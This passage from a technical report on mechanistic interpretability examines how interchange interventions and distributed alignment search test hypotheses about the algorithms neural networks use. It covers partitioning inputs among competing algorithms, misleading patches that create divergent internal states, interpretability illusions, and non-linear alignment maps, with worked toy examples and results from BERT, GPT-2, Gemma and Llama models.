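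They patched one location in BERT between every pair of examples, which took about 7 million patches. They then drew a graph with the examples as nodes and connected two examples if patching succeeded in both directions. The hypothesis holds without exception on a clique, which is a set of nodes that are all connected to each other. No fast method is known for finding the largest clique in a big graph, so they used a greedy search that removes poorly connected nodes until only a clique remains. It found separate cliques of 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples, the largest of which contains less than 4% of the data.

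A set like this can be meaningless if all its inputs have the same value of the variable. Patching between them should then leave the output unchanged, so every patch succeeds, even at a place the network ignores. In this data set, each of the two words is the more general one in half the examples, so an ignored place would give such a set of about 1,300 inputs. The researchers therefore required each set to contain both values.

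They also compared their cliques with those in a random graph where half of all pairs are connected, which would almost never contain a clique of more than 20. This comparison is less convincing, because interventions between inputs with the same value succeed automatically, so those connections aren't random.

The researchers pointed out that BERT might store the word relation in different places for different inputs. BERT could therefore use the same algorithm on an example outside the four cliques but store the word relation somewhere else.

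In 2021, Geiger and colleagues applied the method to sentences with several quantifiers and negations. They tested 13 variables on a sample of 1,000 examples and required each clique to include at least one pair where the patch should change the output. The largest cliques in BERT covered 5.5% to 38.3% of the examples. They also tested an LSTM, an older type of network, which answered only 46% of the test examples correctly. Its largest cliques covered 0.4% to 2.5% of the examples.

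The largest clique, with 383 examples, was for a variable that stores the relation between the grammatical objects of the two sentences. The researchers also tested variants in which the variable depended on slightly more or fewer words. None had a larger clique, but one that also included a noun from the subject reached 372 examples. Clique size is therefore weak evidence for one hypothesis over a similar one.

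Pîslar and colleagues consider this approach too rigid, because a single failed patch keeps two inputs out of the same set. Suppose that 1,000 inputs form 500 couples, and that patches fail only between the two members of each couple. Patches then succeed for 99.9% of pairs, but the largest clique has only 500 inputs, since it can include only one member of each couple.

### Dividing the inputs among several hypotheses

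Pîslar and colleagues allow some failures and test several hypotheses together. They find the groups of inputs for a combined causal model as follows.

1. For each hypothesis, patch between every two inputs in both directions. Give the pair a weight of 1 if both patches succeed, 0.5 if only one succeeds, and 0 if both fail. The average weight within a set of inputs is its IIA, leaving out patches from an input into itself.
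2. Sort the inputs by how well connected they are.
3. Go through the inputs in this order, adding each one to the set if the average weight stays at or above a chosen threshold.
4. Compare the sets for all the hypotheses, and assign the inputs in the largest set to the corresponding algorithm.
5. Remove these inputs and repeat the procedure with the rest. Any inputs that fit no hypothesis go to a trivial model, which computes the answer in one step and says nothing about how.

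The threshold sets the balance between faithfulness (the IIA within the groups) and strength (the share of inputs not assigned to the trivial model). Assigning every input to the trivial model always gives perfect faithfulness, but the resulting hypothesis has no content. Lowering the threshold increases strength by allowing more failed patches. In an illustration with eight inputs and a threshold of 0.4, one hypothesis is assigned five inputs with an average weight of 0.45, so it counts as explaining them even though more than half of the patches between them fail.

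We can run this procedure on the original addition network, with "add x and y first" and "add y and z first" as the hypotheses. With a threshold of 1, it assigns 730 inputs to "add y and z first" and 270 to "add x and y first", while the true numbers are 700 and 300. The 30 misplaced inputs all have x at most 3 and z equal to x, such as (2, 4, 2). Because z equals x, x + y equals y + z and adding z is the same as adding x, so we can't tell from any patch at h which algorithm the network uses on these inputs.

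With a threshold of 0.9, "add y and z first" is assigned about 40 more inputs, although the network uses the other algorithm for all of them. The 730 inputs that fit keep the average high enough for these errors to be included. Strength is 100% at both thresholds, so it can't be used to detect that the boundary has become less accurate.

Averaging the two directions can also hide useful evidence. In the flag network, cross-regime patches of h and the flag together always match "add x and y first" in one direction but usually fail in the other. This asymmetry suggests that the patch moves the selector, but averaging reduces it to a weight of 0.5 for most of these pairs.

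### GPT-2 small on addition and logic

Pîslar and colleagues first used the procedure on the GPT-2 small model they had trained to add three numbers. They tested whether each of its 12 layers held a single input number, the sum of two, or the sum of all three. DAS could locate each input number separately up to layer 4. This changed gradually over the following layers, and by layer 11 DAS could locate only the total.

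The hypothesis that a layer holds the total had perfect IIA at every layer, including the early ones, where the network had not yet added anything. DAS could use a 256-dimensional subspace, which was large enough to carry everything about the input that affected the answer. Patching that subspace gives the source's answer whether or not the network has already computed the total.

Pîslar and colleagues then divided the inputs at layer 7. Combinations of hypotheses covered more inputs than single hypotheses at thresholds of 0.9 and above, but there was no difference at 0.8.

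Some of these combinations don't describe different algorithms. One combines the hypotheses "the layer holds x" and "the layer holds x + y". A network that always adds x and y first would pass through both states. If it finished the first addition by layer 6 for some inputs and only by layer 8 for others, a partition at layer 7 would separate the two groups of inputs. Pîslar and colleagues accordingly describe their hypotheses as different points of a computational process. To check for a difference in timing, a researcher could repeat the partition at later layers and see whether the slower inputs join the other group.

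The second task was to evaluate logical expressions such as "not (not x and y)". There were 64 possible inputs, and Pîslar and colleagues again trained GPT-2 small until it made no errors. The network could evaluate the brackets and then apply the outer "not". Or it could use De Morgan's laws to move the outer "not" inside the brackets, which turns this expression into "x or not y".

At layer 10, with a threshold of 1, the single hypotheses in one comparison covered at most 50% of the inputs, while a combination of two covered 75%. In another comparison, the single hypotheses covered less than 50% and the combination covered 88%.

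These percentages need a baseline, because the procedure doesn't require any patch to change the output. Each variable in these combinations has two possible values, and each value occurs in half of the inputs. If the network ignored the patched place, every patch between inputs with the same value would succeed, so one hypothesis would cover 50% of the inputs. A second would cover half of the rest, for a total of 75%. The first comparison therefore provides little evidence about the network's algorithms, but the 88% in the second is above this baseline.

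The places that DAS found had some effect on the network's output. Over all pairs, a place that the network ignored would have an IIA of about 75% for these variables, and every hypothesis reached at least 80%. But a threshold of 0.8 is not demanding, since at that threshold each hypothesis could cover all 64 inputs by itself, including hypotheses from different algorithms.

### The interchangeability graph

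In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li and colleagues start with a single imperfect hypothesis and look for the inputs on which it works. Their method has the following steps.

1. Keep only the inputs that the network answers correctly, so that ordinary mistakes don't count as failures of the hypothesis.
2. Find an alignment, for example with DAS.
3. Patch between every two inputs and draw the interchangeability graph, in which an edge means that the patches succeeded in both directions.
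4. Search for a large group that contains at least 98% of the possible edges. The search starts separately from each of the ten best-connected inputs and repeatedly adds the input that keeps the density highest. It stops when any addition would bring the density below 98%.
5. Set aside the largest group found. The search can then continue among the remaining inputs, and those left at the end form a group of their own.
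6. Train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to.

With the 98% threshold, one failure no longer excludes an input. A group of 100 inputs has 4,950 pairs, and up to 99 of them may fail.

The classifier uses either human-labelled properties or features from a sparse autoencoder, which breaks down an internal state into many possible features, only a few of which are active at once. If the classifier works on new inputs, the boundary is more than an accident of the sample. But the first experiment shows that a boundary can be reproducible without separating two algorithms.

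### A missing variable

In the first experiment, GPT-2 small read six symbols and evaluated the rule "(A and B) or C". A is true if the third and fifth symbols differ, B if the first and sixth differ, and C if the second and fourth are the same. The network was 99.7% accurate.

Li and colleagues deliberately began with an incomplete hypothesis, whose only variable was the final answer. DAS found an almost perfect match at the end of the computation and a partial one earlier, with an IIA of about 0.78. They drew the graph for the earlier location and found two groups of inputs, one where "A and B" was false and one where it was true. IIA was high within each group and low between them.

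The table appears to show two regimes, probably because the earlier place holds only C. When "A and B" is false, C determines the answer, so C is a perfect substitute for it. When "A and B" is true, the answer is true regardless of C. A place that held only C would therefore produce the results in the table.

| "A and B" in the base | "A and B" in the source | Predicted output | Network's output | Patches that succeed |
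|---|---|---|---|---|
| False | False | The source's C | The source's C | 100% |
| False | True | True | The source's C | 50% |
| True | False | The source's C | True | 50% |
| True | True | True | True | 100% |

A, B and C are each true half of the time, so "A and B" is true for a quarter of the inputs. The four rows make up 9/16, 3/16, 3/16 and 1/16 of all patches, and the predicted overall IIA is 81%. This is close to the measured 78%, which supports the explanation.

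The bottom row also shows that a perfect score within a group can be uninformative. Every input in that group has the answer "true", so no patch between them could have changed the output.

Li and colleagues concluded that the hypothesis needed another variable, for "A and B". After adding it, they found an almost perfect match for it at one place in the network and a partial match at an earlier one. When they repeated the procedure at the earlier place, the inputs again divided into two groups, this time according to A. They thus recovered the whole rule, starting from a hypothesis that contained only the answer. They also concluded that the network computes "(A and B) or C" directly, rather than the equivalent "(A or C) and (B or C)".

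The network thus seems to use one algorithm for all inputs. The two groups appeared because the hypothesis lacked a variable and because C alone gives the right answer on most inputs. Such groups help improve a hypothesis, which is the method's main purpose, but here they don't mark a boundary between two algorithms.

### A gradual change with a sharp boundary

In the second experiment, Li and colleagues returned to entity binding and tested the positional hypothesis on Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, using 512 prompts with ten groups of words each. They patched the entire state after layer 15 at the last position of the prompt.

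Only 24% of the possible edges were in the graph. The well-explained inputs were mostly questions about groups near the start or end of the list, and the others were mostly about groups in the middle. This agrees with what Gur-Arieh and colleagues found by plotting success against position, but here the division came from the graph, without sorting the prompts by position.

A classifier that used only the position in the list assigned the first three groups and the last one to the well-explained set. On new inputs, the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) within this set was 90%, and 81% of the possible edges were present. A classifier that used the model's internal features did better, with an IIA of 98% and 97% of the possible edges present.

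Position alone therefore doesn't determine whether the hypothesis works. Li and colleagues take the higher score as evidence that the model's representations contain the distinction. This is plausible, but a classifier can also improve its score by admitting fewer inputs, so the comparison is fair only if the two sets are similar in size.

The boundary between the third and fourth groups is a cut-off in a gradually changing mixture of mechanisms. With a density threshold of 90% instead of 98%, the search could draw the boundary elsewhere for the same network.

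### Groups of cities that share a language

The third experiment used *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that tests whether a method can separate different facts about the same thing. For example, a model's internal state for "Paris" may contain its country, language, continent and time zone. Suppose we replace the part of that state that supposedly holds the language with the same part from "Tokyo". If the method has isolated the language, the model should complete "People in Paris speak" with "Japanese", but still answer that Paris is in Europe.

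Huang and colleagues use two scores to evaluate patches. The Cause score is the share of patches that change the intended fact as predicted, and the Iso score is the share that leave the other facts unchanged. Their method, multi-task distributed alignment search (MDAS), trains a subspace to do well on both.

Li and colleagues used MDAS to find where Llama-3.1-8B represents the language of a city. On held-out data, the IIA was only 14.3%, and the graph contained about 10% of the possible edges. Yet they found one group made up mostly of English-speaking cities and another of Spanish-speaking cities, each with an IIA of about 98%. The remaining cities formed a loose group with a very low IIA. A classifier based on internal features predicted the groups with 90% accuracy.

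A patch from London into San Francisco should leave the answer as "English", and it will do so even if the patched subspace has no effect. The same is true of any two cities that share a language. If about one pair of cities in ten shares a language, an ineffective subspace would produce the entire 10% density. English and Spanish would then form the largest groups because they are the most common languages in the benchmark, so the size of these groups doesn't by itself show that the model has a special way of recalling those languages.

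Li and colleagues suggest instead that MDAS isolates the language from other facts only by reducing it to a few coarse clusters. Under both interpretations, the alignment is at fault, and the groups aren't evidence of different algorithms. The requirement that Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2020 would have ruled out a group of cities that share one language, because such a group contains only one value of the variable.

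The way MDAS is trained may well produce a subspace that has no effect when patched. A patch that does nothing leaves all the other facts unchanged, so its Iso score is almost perfect. Huang and colleagues average the Cause and Iso scores, so such a patch would score about 50%. In their tests on Llama2-7B, replacing the entire state scored about 40%, and MDAS, the best method, scored 60% on new entities and 66% on new prompts. Li and colleagues tried to counteract this problem by weighting the language examples five times as heavily as the others.

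Language is also a hard variable to isolate. Huang and colleagues found that all five supervised methods they tested had trouble separating a city's language from its country.

Other results confirm that the alignment method can make a large difference. In *MIB*, patching the entire state of Gemma-2 2B failed to isolate a city's country, while DAS had a high IIA in the middle layers. An interchangeability graph based on full-state patching would have made the hypothesis look much worse, even with the same network and inputs. In a competition on the same benchmark, described in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), non-linear alignment methods brought substantial further improvements.

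A researcher who finds a group of inputs that the hypothesis explains poorly should therefore try another alignment before concluding that those inputs use a different algorithm. Training a separate alignment on that group alone would be a useful first test. If the same hypothesis then succeeds on patches within the group that should change the output, the network may be using the same algorithm for those inputs but storing the variable elsewhere.

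### When groups are evidence of different algorithms

Requiring patches to change the output removes one source of misleading groups, but others remain. To see this, suppose we search the original addition network with only the hypothesis "add y and z first" and accept only complete cliques.

The search first finds the same 730 inputs as before, then splits the other 270 into 11 more cliques of 10 to 30 inputs each. Every patch succeeds within a clique and fails between cliques, and most patches within a clique change the output. The network has only two algorithms, but the usual signs indicate 12 regimes.

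The hypothesis is false for all 270 of these inputs. Its predictions are correct within each small clique because x − z is the same for every input in the clique. The classifier step wouldn't reveal the mistake, since x − z is easy to compute for any new input.

Testing a second hypothesis solves the problem. "Add x and y first" succeeds on every pair among the 270 inputs, so one simple algorithm explains all the inputs that the first hypothesis had split into 11 groups. This is much better evidence of a second regime than the first hypothesis's failure. The procedure of Pîslar and colleagues has the same advantage, because it compares several hypotheses from the start. The experiments on logic and on languages didn't include a second algorithm that succeeded where the first one failed.

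A second hypothesis will cover some inputs by chance, particularly if the researcher tries many hypotheses and keeps the best combination. The researcher then needs to correct the score, because they chose the groups after seeing the results.

Another way to avoid circular reasoning is to group the inputs without a high-level hypothesis. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, estimate how much each connection in a model contributes to the answer on each input, then group inputs with similar patterns. They search for a circuit for each group and measure how well it reproduces the model's behaviour on other inputs. As a control, they do the same with random groups.

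A good overall score doesn't rule out several mechanisms. In one experiment, researchers searched Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for a single circuit, using an equal mixture of addition problems and entity-binding prompts. On a scale where 1 means that the circuit fully reproduces the model's preference for the right answer, it scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding. The circuit found on addition alone scored −0.17 on entity binding, and the circuit found on entity binding alone scored 0.12 on addition. The mixed circuit did well on both tasks because it contained parts of both single-task circuits.

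Rai and colleagues also compared 136 pairs of variants of the same task, such as shorter and longer versions of a prompt. In 43 pairs, the circuit for each variant also worked on the other. In 86, only one of the two circuits worked on the other variant, and in 7, neither did.

The seven pairs are the best candidates for different mechanisms, and the automatic grouping mostly separated their variants. The circuits from these groups clearly matched the variants in four of the seven pairs, while random groups showed a boundary in two. For the other 129 pairs, the automatic groups were not consistently clearer than random ones, so without the random control some of those divisions might have been mistaken for evidence of different mechanisms.

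The number of groups was unreliable here too. When the researchers mixed two tasks for GPT-2 small, the method produced seven groups. It correctly separated the two tasks, since no group contained inputs from both, but it also split each task into several groups. Rai and colleagues treat their groups as hypotheses about mechanisms, which still need testing.

Their results for entity binding also suggest a gradual change. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuits for questions about neighbouring positions in the list shared 60% to 76% of their combined connections. As the distance between positions grew, the overlap fell steadily, to 41% between the first and eighth, and the circuits worked less well on each other's questions.

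## When does a patch between algorithms give a misleading result?

A patch combines parts of two runs, which can put the network in a divergent state, meaning an internal state that no ordinary input produces. The patched output then shows how the network responds to that state, and it can match a hypothesis about ordinary runs by accident.

### How a patch leaves the natural range

In the original addition network, the second step uses h, x and z. When x is 2, h ranges from 3 to 12 in ordinary runs. If we copy h from (3, 10, 1) into the base run on (2, 4, 5), h becomes 13, which no input with x = 2 produces. Both inputs are in the same regime because x is at most 3 in each, so even a patch within one regime can create a divergent state.

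In this network, patching creates a combination of h, x and z that no input produces in 38% of cross-regime pairs, compared with 29% of within-regime pairs. The gap is modest, and the share is already 33% among pairs with x above 3 in both inputs. The gap is much larger in the flag network. If we copy h and the flag together across regimes, no input produces any of the patched states, because the flag is naturally 1 only when x is at most 3 and 2 only when x is larger. Within regimes, the share remains 29%.

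Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, prove that patches leave the natural range of states for most shapes that range could have. Suppose the natural states for one class of inputs fill a disc of radius r. One state lies at the disc's rightmost point and another at its topmost point. If we copy the horizontal coordinate of the first state into the second, the new state is r to the right of the centre and r above it. Its distance from the centre is √2 × r, about 1.41r, so it lies outside the disc.

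They prove in general that all such patches stay inside a set of states only if the set contains every combination of the values its coordinates take. Among convex shapes, which have no dents or holes, only a box with sides parallel to the axes meets this condition.

The theorem suggests why patches between algorithms may be riskier than patches within one. Suppose the states in one regime fill a square where both coordinates run from 0 to 1, and the states in the other fill a square where both run from 2 to 3. Patching one coordinate within a regime keeps the state in that regime's square, but patching it across regimes always puts the state outside both squares, because it combines a value from 0 to 1 with a value from 2 to 3. If the regimes differed only in the copied coordinate, the patched state would fall in the source's square, so the added risk depends on how the regimes differ. The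 added risk in trained networks is an inference, because Grant and colleagues did not compare within-regime with cross-regime pairs.

Grant and colleagues did measure how far altered states diverge from natural ones in language models, for three methods. One adds the average difference between two conditions to a state, another replaces a state with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of it, and the third, Boundless DAS, is a version of DAS that also learns how many dimensions to swap. Only Boundless DAS is an interchange intervention. They used the earth mover's distance, which is roughly the average distance the points in one cloud must move to turn it into another. For all three methods, the altered states were further from the natural states than a comparable set of natural states was. Grant and colleagues note that this does not make the methods invalid or their findings wrong.

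### Harmless and harmful divergence

Some divergence has no effect on the output. If the next layer multiplies the state by a matrix W, any change v with Wv = 0 disappears at that step. More generally, later layers may depend only on the sign of a number. A patch could then put a small positive number in a state that always has a large one in ordinary runs without changing the network's behavior.

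Grant and colleagues describe two harmful kinds of divergence. A patch may activate a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs of the relevant kind but affects the output after the intervention. A patch may also cause a dormant change, which has no visible effect in the contexts the researcher tests but alters the output in others.

They illustrate a hidden pathway with a small network. Its state has four numbers, a, b, c and d, which feed three units:

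$$u_1 = \max(0,\ 0.75a + 0.25b + 0.5d - 0.5), \quad u_2 = \max(0,\ b - 0.5), \quad u_3 = \max(0,\ a + b - c - d)$$

The network adds the three units and assigns the input to class A if the total is positive, and otherwise to class B. Each class contains two kinds of case. The average state is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) for class A and (0, 0, 1, 0.5) for class B, so the average difference, A minus B, is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The table shows the result of adding this difference to the class-B states. Its last row shows a further patch, calculated for this report.

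| State | (a, b, c, d) | u₁ | u₂ | u₃ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, case 1 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A, case 2 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B, case 1 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B, case 2 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B, case 1, plus the difference | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Class B, case 2, plus the difference | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
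| Class A, case 2, with a copied from case 1 | (1, 1, 1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |

The intervention switches both class-B cases to class A, so it seems to isolate what separates the classes. In case 2, the switch comes from u₁, which also responds to natural class-A inputs. But in case 1, the switch comes entirely from u₃, which is 0 on every natural input.

Adding an average difference is not an interchange intervention, because the new values don't come from a single source run. But an interchange intervention can also activate u₃, as the last row shows. The two kinds of class-A case reach a positive total through different units, somewhat like two regimes. When we copy *a* from one into the other, the network still outputs "class A", as expected for two inputs in that class, but half of the total comes from u₃.

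Grant and colleagues report that first moving the patched state to the nearest mixture of natural class-A states removes the switch to class A. They take this to confirm that divergence caused the switch. The evidence is weaker than it seems, because the nearest mixture in both cases is the class-A average, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which is not a natural state either. Its total is 0, so the correction also removes the switch in case 2, even though that switch did not depend on u₃.

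To illustrate a dormant change, they add a third class, C, and a context-dependent number v. Class A now scores u₁ + u₂ + 0.5u₃, class B always scores 0.25, and class C scores u₃ + v − 1. The highest score wins, and a tie between A and B goes to A. With the average difference added, class-B case 1 scores 0.25 for A, 0.25 for B and v − 0.5 for C. At v = 0 the answer is A, as the researcher hoped. At v = 1 the answer is C, although no natural input gives C unless v exceeds 1.25. A base input's regime could act as this kind of context, so a patch that seems safe on bases from one regime may behave differently on bases from the other.

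### Training the alignment to avoid divergence

Grant and colleagues tried to reduce divergence by adding a term to the loss used to train the alignment. For each patch, this term penalises the distance between the patched state and the average of natural states that have the variable values the patched state should represent.

With Boundless DAS on a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small weight on the term reduced divergence without lowering IIA. Another version of the term applies only to the subspaces aligned with variables. On artificial data with ten classes, training with this version alone gave a divergence of 0.007, compared with 0.032 for ordinary DAS training, while IIA was about the same (0.999 compared with 0.997). Alignments trained with the new term also worked better on unfamiliar classes. Across 30 training runs, greater divergence went with lower IIA on those classes,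 and a linear fit explained 73% of the variation.

The term reduces the divergence but doesn't guarantee that a patch avoids hidden pathways. The evidence for better transfer comes only from simple artificial tasks, and the method doesn't distinguish harmful from harmless divergence.

For patches between algorithms, the required average may also not exist, because there may be no natural states to average. In the flag network, no natural state combines x = 2 with a flag of 2. A researcher could leave out such pairs, but they include the ones that test whether the selector moves. Where natural states exist, their average can still be unnatural, as the class-A average above was. An average over inputs from two regimes could lie between the regimes, where neither algorithm operates.

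### How a learned subspace can succeed for the wrong reason

DAS selects a subspace by its effect on the output, so it may find one that works through an unusual state. In the flag network, it could falsely succeed by including the flag in the subspace. A different kind of false success is possible even when the network stores no usable selector.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how to construct such a subspace from two directions. The disconnected direction differs between inputs but has no effect on later layers. The dormant direction stays the same on natural inputs but would change the output if it changed. The paper's toy network turns a number x into the state (x, 0, x) and outputs twice the second number plus the third, which equals x.

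If the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, the states are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Patching along the diagonal between the first two coordinates changes their sum to the source's value, 5, and keeps their difference at the base's value, 1. The patched state is (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch has transferred the input perfectly, although the third coordinate, which normally carries it, has not changed.

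We can adapt this to the addition network. Let the first step also store a record m, which is 1 when x is at most 3 and 2 otherwise, and a number u, which is always 0. No later step reads m. The second step still chooses its rule by testing x, but it would use the opposite rule if u were more than 0.4 away from 0, which never happens in an ordinary run.

Suppose we patch from (7, 1, 4) into (2, 4, 5) along the diagonal between m and u. This sets m + u to 2, its value in the source, and leaves m − u at 1, its value in the base, so m is 1.5 and u is 0.5. The second step now adds x instead of z, and the output is 6 + 2 = 8. The selector model predicts the same output when only the selector changes. A search that optimizes for this output could report that the network stores a selector, even though the network selects by testing x.

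Patches within a regime would not reveal the mistake, because m and u are the same in both runs. Copying all of m and u between regimes would reveal it. That patch sets m to 2 but leaves u at 0, so the output stays at 11.

### The dispute over illusions

Makelov and colleagues call such a result an interpretability illusion and report one in GPT-2 small. The model had to complete a sentence with the correct one of two names, and the patch was meant to carry the order of the names. They measured how much of the model's preference for the correct name each patch removed. Patching the entire hidden state of one MLP made the preference 8% stronger, but patching only a single direction that DAS found within that state removed 46.7% of it. When they took out the component of that direction that the MLP's output weights ignore, the patch removed only 13.5%. They argue that the learned direction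 worked mostly by activating a pathway that the model does not normally use.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the same test rejects a direction that both sides consider genuine. In the toy network, this direction is the third coordinate, which carries the input. Removing the component that the output weights ignore leaves only 20% of the patch's effect, so a patch from input 5 into a run on input 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5.

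Wu and colleagues also consider the GPT-2 evidence weak, because the learned direction changed the model's choice of name in only 4.2% of cases. They see this as a failure to find any structure. Makelov and colleagues prefer to measure how strongly the model prefers one name, since several components often contribute to one signal and changing a single component need not reverse the answer. In another experiment, on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues trained and tested each direction on the same single pair of facts, which Wu and colleagues criticise as overfitting.

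The two sides also disagree about how to interpret a well-supported case. Wu and colleagues would treat it as a discovery about the network's latent causal structure, not an illusion. That is reasonable if the question is what the network can do. But whatever we call the result, the claim that the network normally selects its algorithm through m and u would still be false in our example.

### Training objectives that inflate effects

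The gap between part of a state and the whole state is not limited to contrived cases. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain when a part has a larger effect than the whole. Let Δ be the difference between the source state and the base state, and let w describe how strongly the output responds to each coordinate. For small changes, patching along a direction d of length 1 has the effect

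$$e(d) = (w \cdot d)(d \cdot \Delta)$$

The effects of perpendicular directions add up to the effect of copying the whole state, so one direction can have a larger effect than the whole state only if the combined effect of the others has the opposite sign. For example, if Δ = (1, 0) and w = (0, 1), the inputs differ only in a coordinate that doesn't affect the output. Copying the whole state then has no effect, but patching along the diagonals (1, 1) and (1, −1) has effects of 0.5 and −0.5. A search for the direction with the largest effect will choose the first diagonal.

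They tested this in 14 language models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. Copying the whole of the last state before the output gives exactly the source's output, so the full effect there is known. The usual DAS objective keeps rewarding a higher probability for the predicted answer. With that objective, DAS exceeded the full effect in 1,096 of the 1,124 cases where a single direction clearly could. Its median effect was 1.64 to 3.00 times the full effect, depending on the model. When they changed only the objective, so that DAS was trained to match the full effect, the median difference from it was 3.0%.

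They also compared DAS with copying the whole state at 18,221 places inside six small models. DAS had a significantly larger effect at 16,489 of them. In one example, a model read a movie review and then judged the movie. Copying the whole state at the verb "cherished" in layer 10 produced 9% of the effect of switching the entire input, while patching only the direction DAS learned produced 86%. At 4,300 places, DAS had an effect but copying the whole state had no significant positive effect, even in combination with another part of the sentence. Most of these DAS effects were small, with a median of 4% of the full effect.

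An inflated effect can also raise interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). At 8,800 of the 16,489 places, patching the learned direction gave significantly higher IIA than patching the whole state, with medians of 0.33 for the direction and 0.16 for the whole state. But IIA can't show that the direction has a larger effect when both patches already succeed on every pair.

Tanyel and Ayvaz did not sort their pairs by algorithm, and copying the whole state is an imperfect reference when the selector can change. In the flag network, with (2, 4, 5) as the source and (7, 1, 4) as the base, copying h raises the output from 12 to 13, copying the flag lowers it to 9, and copying both lowers it to 10. Copying h alone and copying the whole state move the output in opposite directions, even though h does carry a partial sum. If patching a subspace has a larger effect than patching the whole state, that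 is a reason to investigate further, but it does not by itself show that the subspace is the wrong one.

### Alignment maps that do part of the calculation

DAS rotates the state before swapping part of it. Some methods use a more flexible alignment map, which can apply a non-linear transformation as long as it is reversible. Such a map can make a false hypothesis pass on every pair of inputs.

For example, suppose we test "add x and y first" on the original addition network with a map that can read x and z. The map leaves h unchanged when x is at most 3. When x is larger, h is y + z, so the map replaces it with h + x − z, which equals x + y. We then copy the map's output from the source and reverse the map on the base.

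With (2, 4, 5) as the source and (7, 1, 4) as the base, the copied number is 6. Reversing the map gives h = 6 + 4 − 7 = 3, and the network outputs 3 + 7 = 10, as the hypothesis predicts. The output matches the prediction on all million pairs, so the IIA is 100%. A similar map also gives 100% for "add y and z first". The network has not changed, and the map now does the calculation that the network is supposed to do under the hypothesis.

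Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the alignment map can be arbitrarily complex, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that solves it. The proof assumes that the set of possible inputs is countable and that the network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables. It also assumes that each layer preserves enough information to distinguish every input and has some state that leads to each possible output.

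Their experiments went beyond the theorem by including networks that could not solve the task. When the task was to compare two pairs of objects, a flexible map reached an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) above 80% in an untrained network. When the task was to choose the correct name, it reached nearly 100% in untrained Pythia models. With linear maps, IIA in the largest Pythia model tested rose during training roughly in line with the model's accuracy.

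The flexible map for the name task failed on names absent from its training data, so testing on new inputs can expose a map that has memorised its examples. Such a test would not expose the map in our addition example, which uses a general formula. A better test there is to fit the map on one regime and keep it fixed for patches into the other. A map fitted on inputs with x at most 3 could leave h unchanged, and "add x and y first" would then fail on most patches into a base with larger x.

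### When an unnatural state is still informative

Patching in a divergent state can show how later layers behave even if that state never occurs naturally. The original addition network adds z to a 19 at h just as it does to a 9, even when x is 2. This supports the claim that the second step adds z to whatever number is at h, but not the claim that the network ever computes 19 there when x is 2.

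Grant and colleagues likewise argue that the harm depends on what the researcher is claiming. A researcher might deliberately move a state in a direction that later layers should ignore, to check that they do. Conversely, a change that has no effect on the final output can still mislead someone who is studying the steps in between. For a patch between algorithms, claiming that the base's later layers can use the patched value requires less evidence than claiming that both algorithms store their partial results in the same way.

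### Checks for a patch between algorithms

To measure how far a patched state lies from natural ones, Grant and colleagues suggest finding the nearest natural states of the intended class, fitting a flat surface to them, and measuring the patched state's distance from it. They then add the same displacement to other natural states to see whether the output changes. Within-regime patches at the same place would be a useful baseline for cross-regime patches.

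A patch can mislead even when it moves the state only a short distance. As Tanyel and Ayvaz point out, patching a learned direction never moves a state further than copying the whole state does. In the example with m and u, the misleading patch moves the state by 0.71 and the harmless one moves it by 1. It therefore also helps to list the units that become active after a patch but stay inactive on natural inputs. These include u in that example and u₃ in the small classification network.

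Researchers need to test for dormant changes in other contexts. They can repeat the patch with different surrounding text and with base inputs from both regimes, although they can't test every context. If the effect changes, they should limit the claim to the contexts where the patch worked.

Repeating the alignment search on a randomly initialised network shows how much success the search can produce without any learned algorithm. This is a good control for a very flexible map. But it applies to the whole network, and Tanyel and Ayvaz note that it doesn't show whether the trained network uses a particular place. It might also miss the map in our addition example, because that map relies on sums that the trained network computes.

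The learned patch can be compared at each place with patches that use untrained subspaces, either by copying the whole state or by patching along the average difference between two groups of inputs. In Tanyel and Ayvaz's experiments, the average difference had nearly the same effect as the whole state on most tasks. They also recommend repeating the learned patch with all later attention patterns fixed at their values from the base run. At the 4,300 places where only the learned direction had a clear effect, fixing these patterns removed 75% of the total effect, so most of it came from changes in where the model attended.

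## How should interchange intervention accuracy be computed when some pairs cross algorithms?

A single IIA figure averages over within-regime and cross-regime pairs. To separate them, we can group the pairs by the regime of the base and the regime of the source:

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \sum_{a}\sum_{b} w(a)\,w(b)\,A(a,b)$$

Here a is the regime of the base, b is the regime of the source, and w is a regime's share of the inputs. A(a,b) is the share of patches that succeed when the base comes from regime a and the source from regime b. The formula is exact when the score covers every ordered pair, and it is correct on average when the researcher draws bases and sources independently from the same inputs.

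Suppose that "add x and y first" is true for a share p of the inputs, and ignore coincidental matches. In the original addition network, a patch doesn't change the selector, so it succeeds only if both inputs belong to that regime. In the flag network, copying h and the flag together also carries over the source's selector, so a patch succeeds whenever the source belongs to the regime. If we count only pairs inside the regime, every patch succeeds in both networks.

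| Share of inputs for which the hypothesis is true | Selector stays (p²) | Selector moves (p) | Only pairs inside the regime |
|---|---|---|---|
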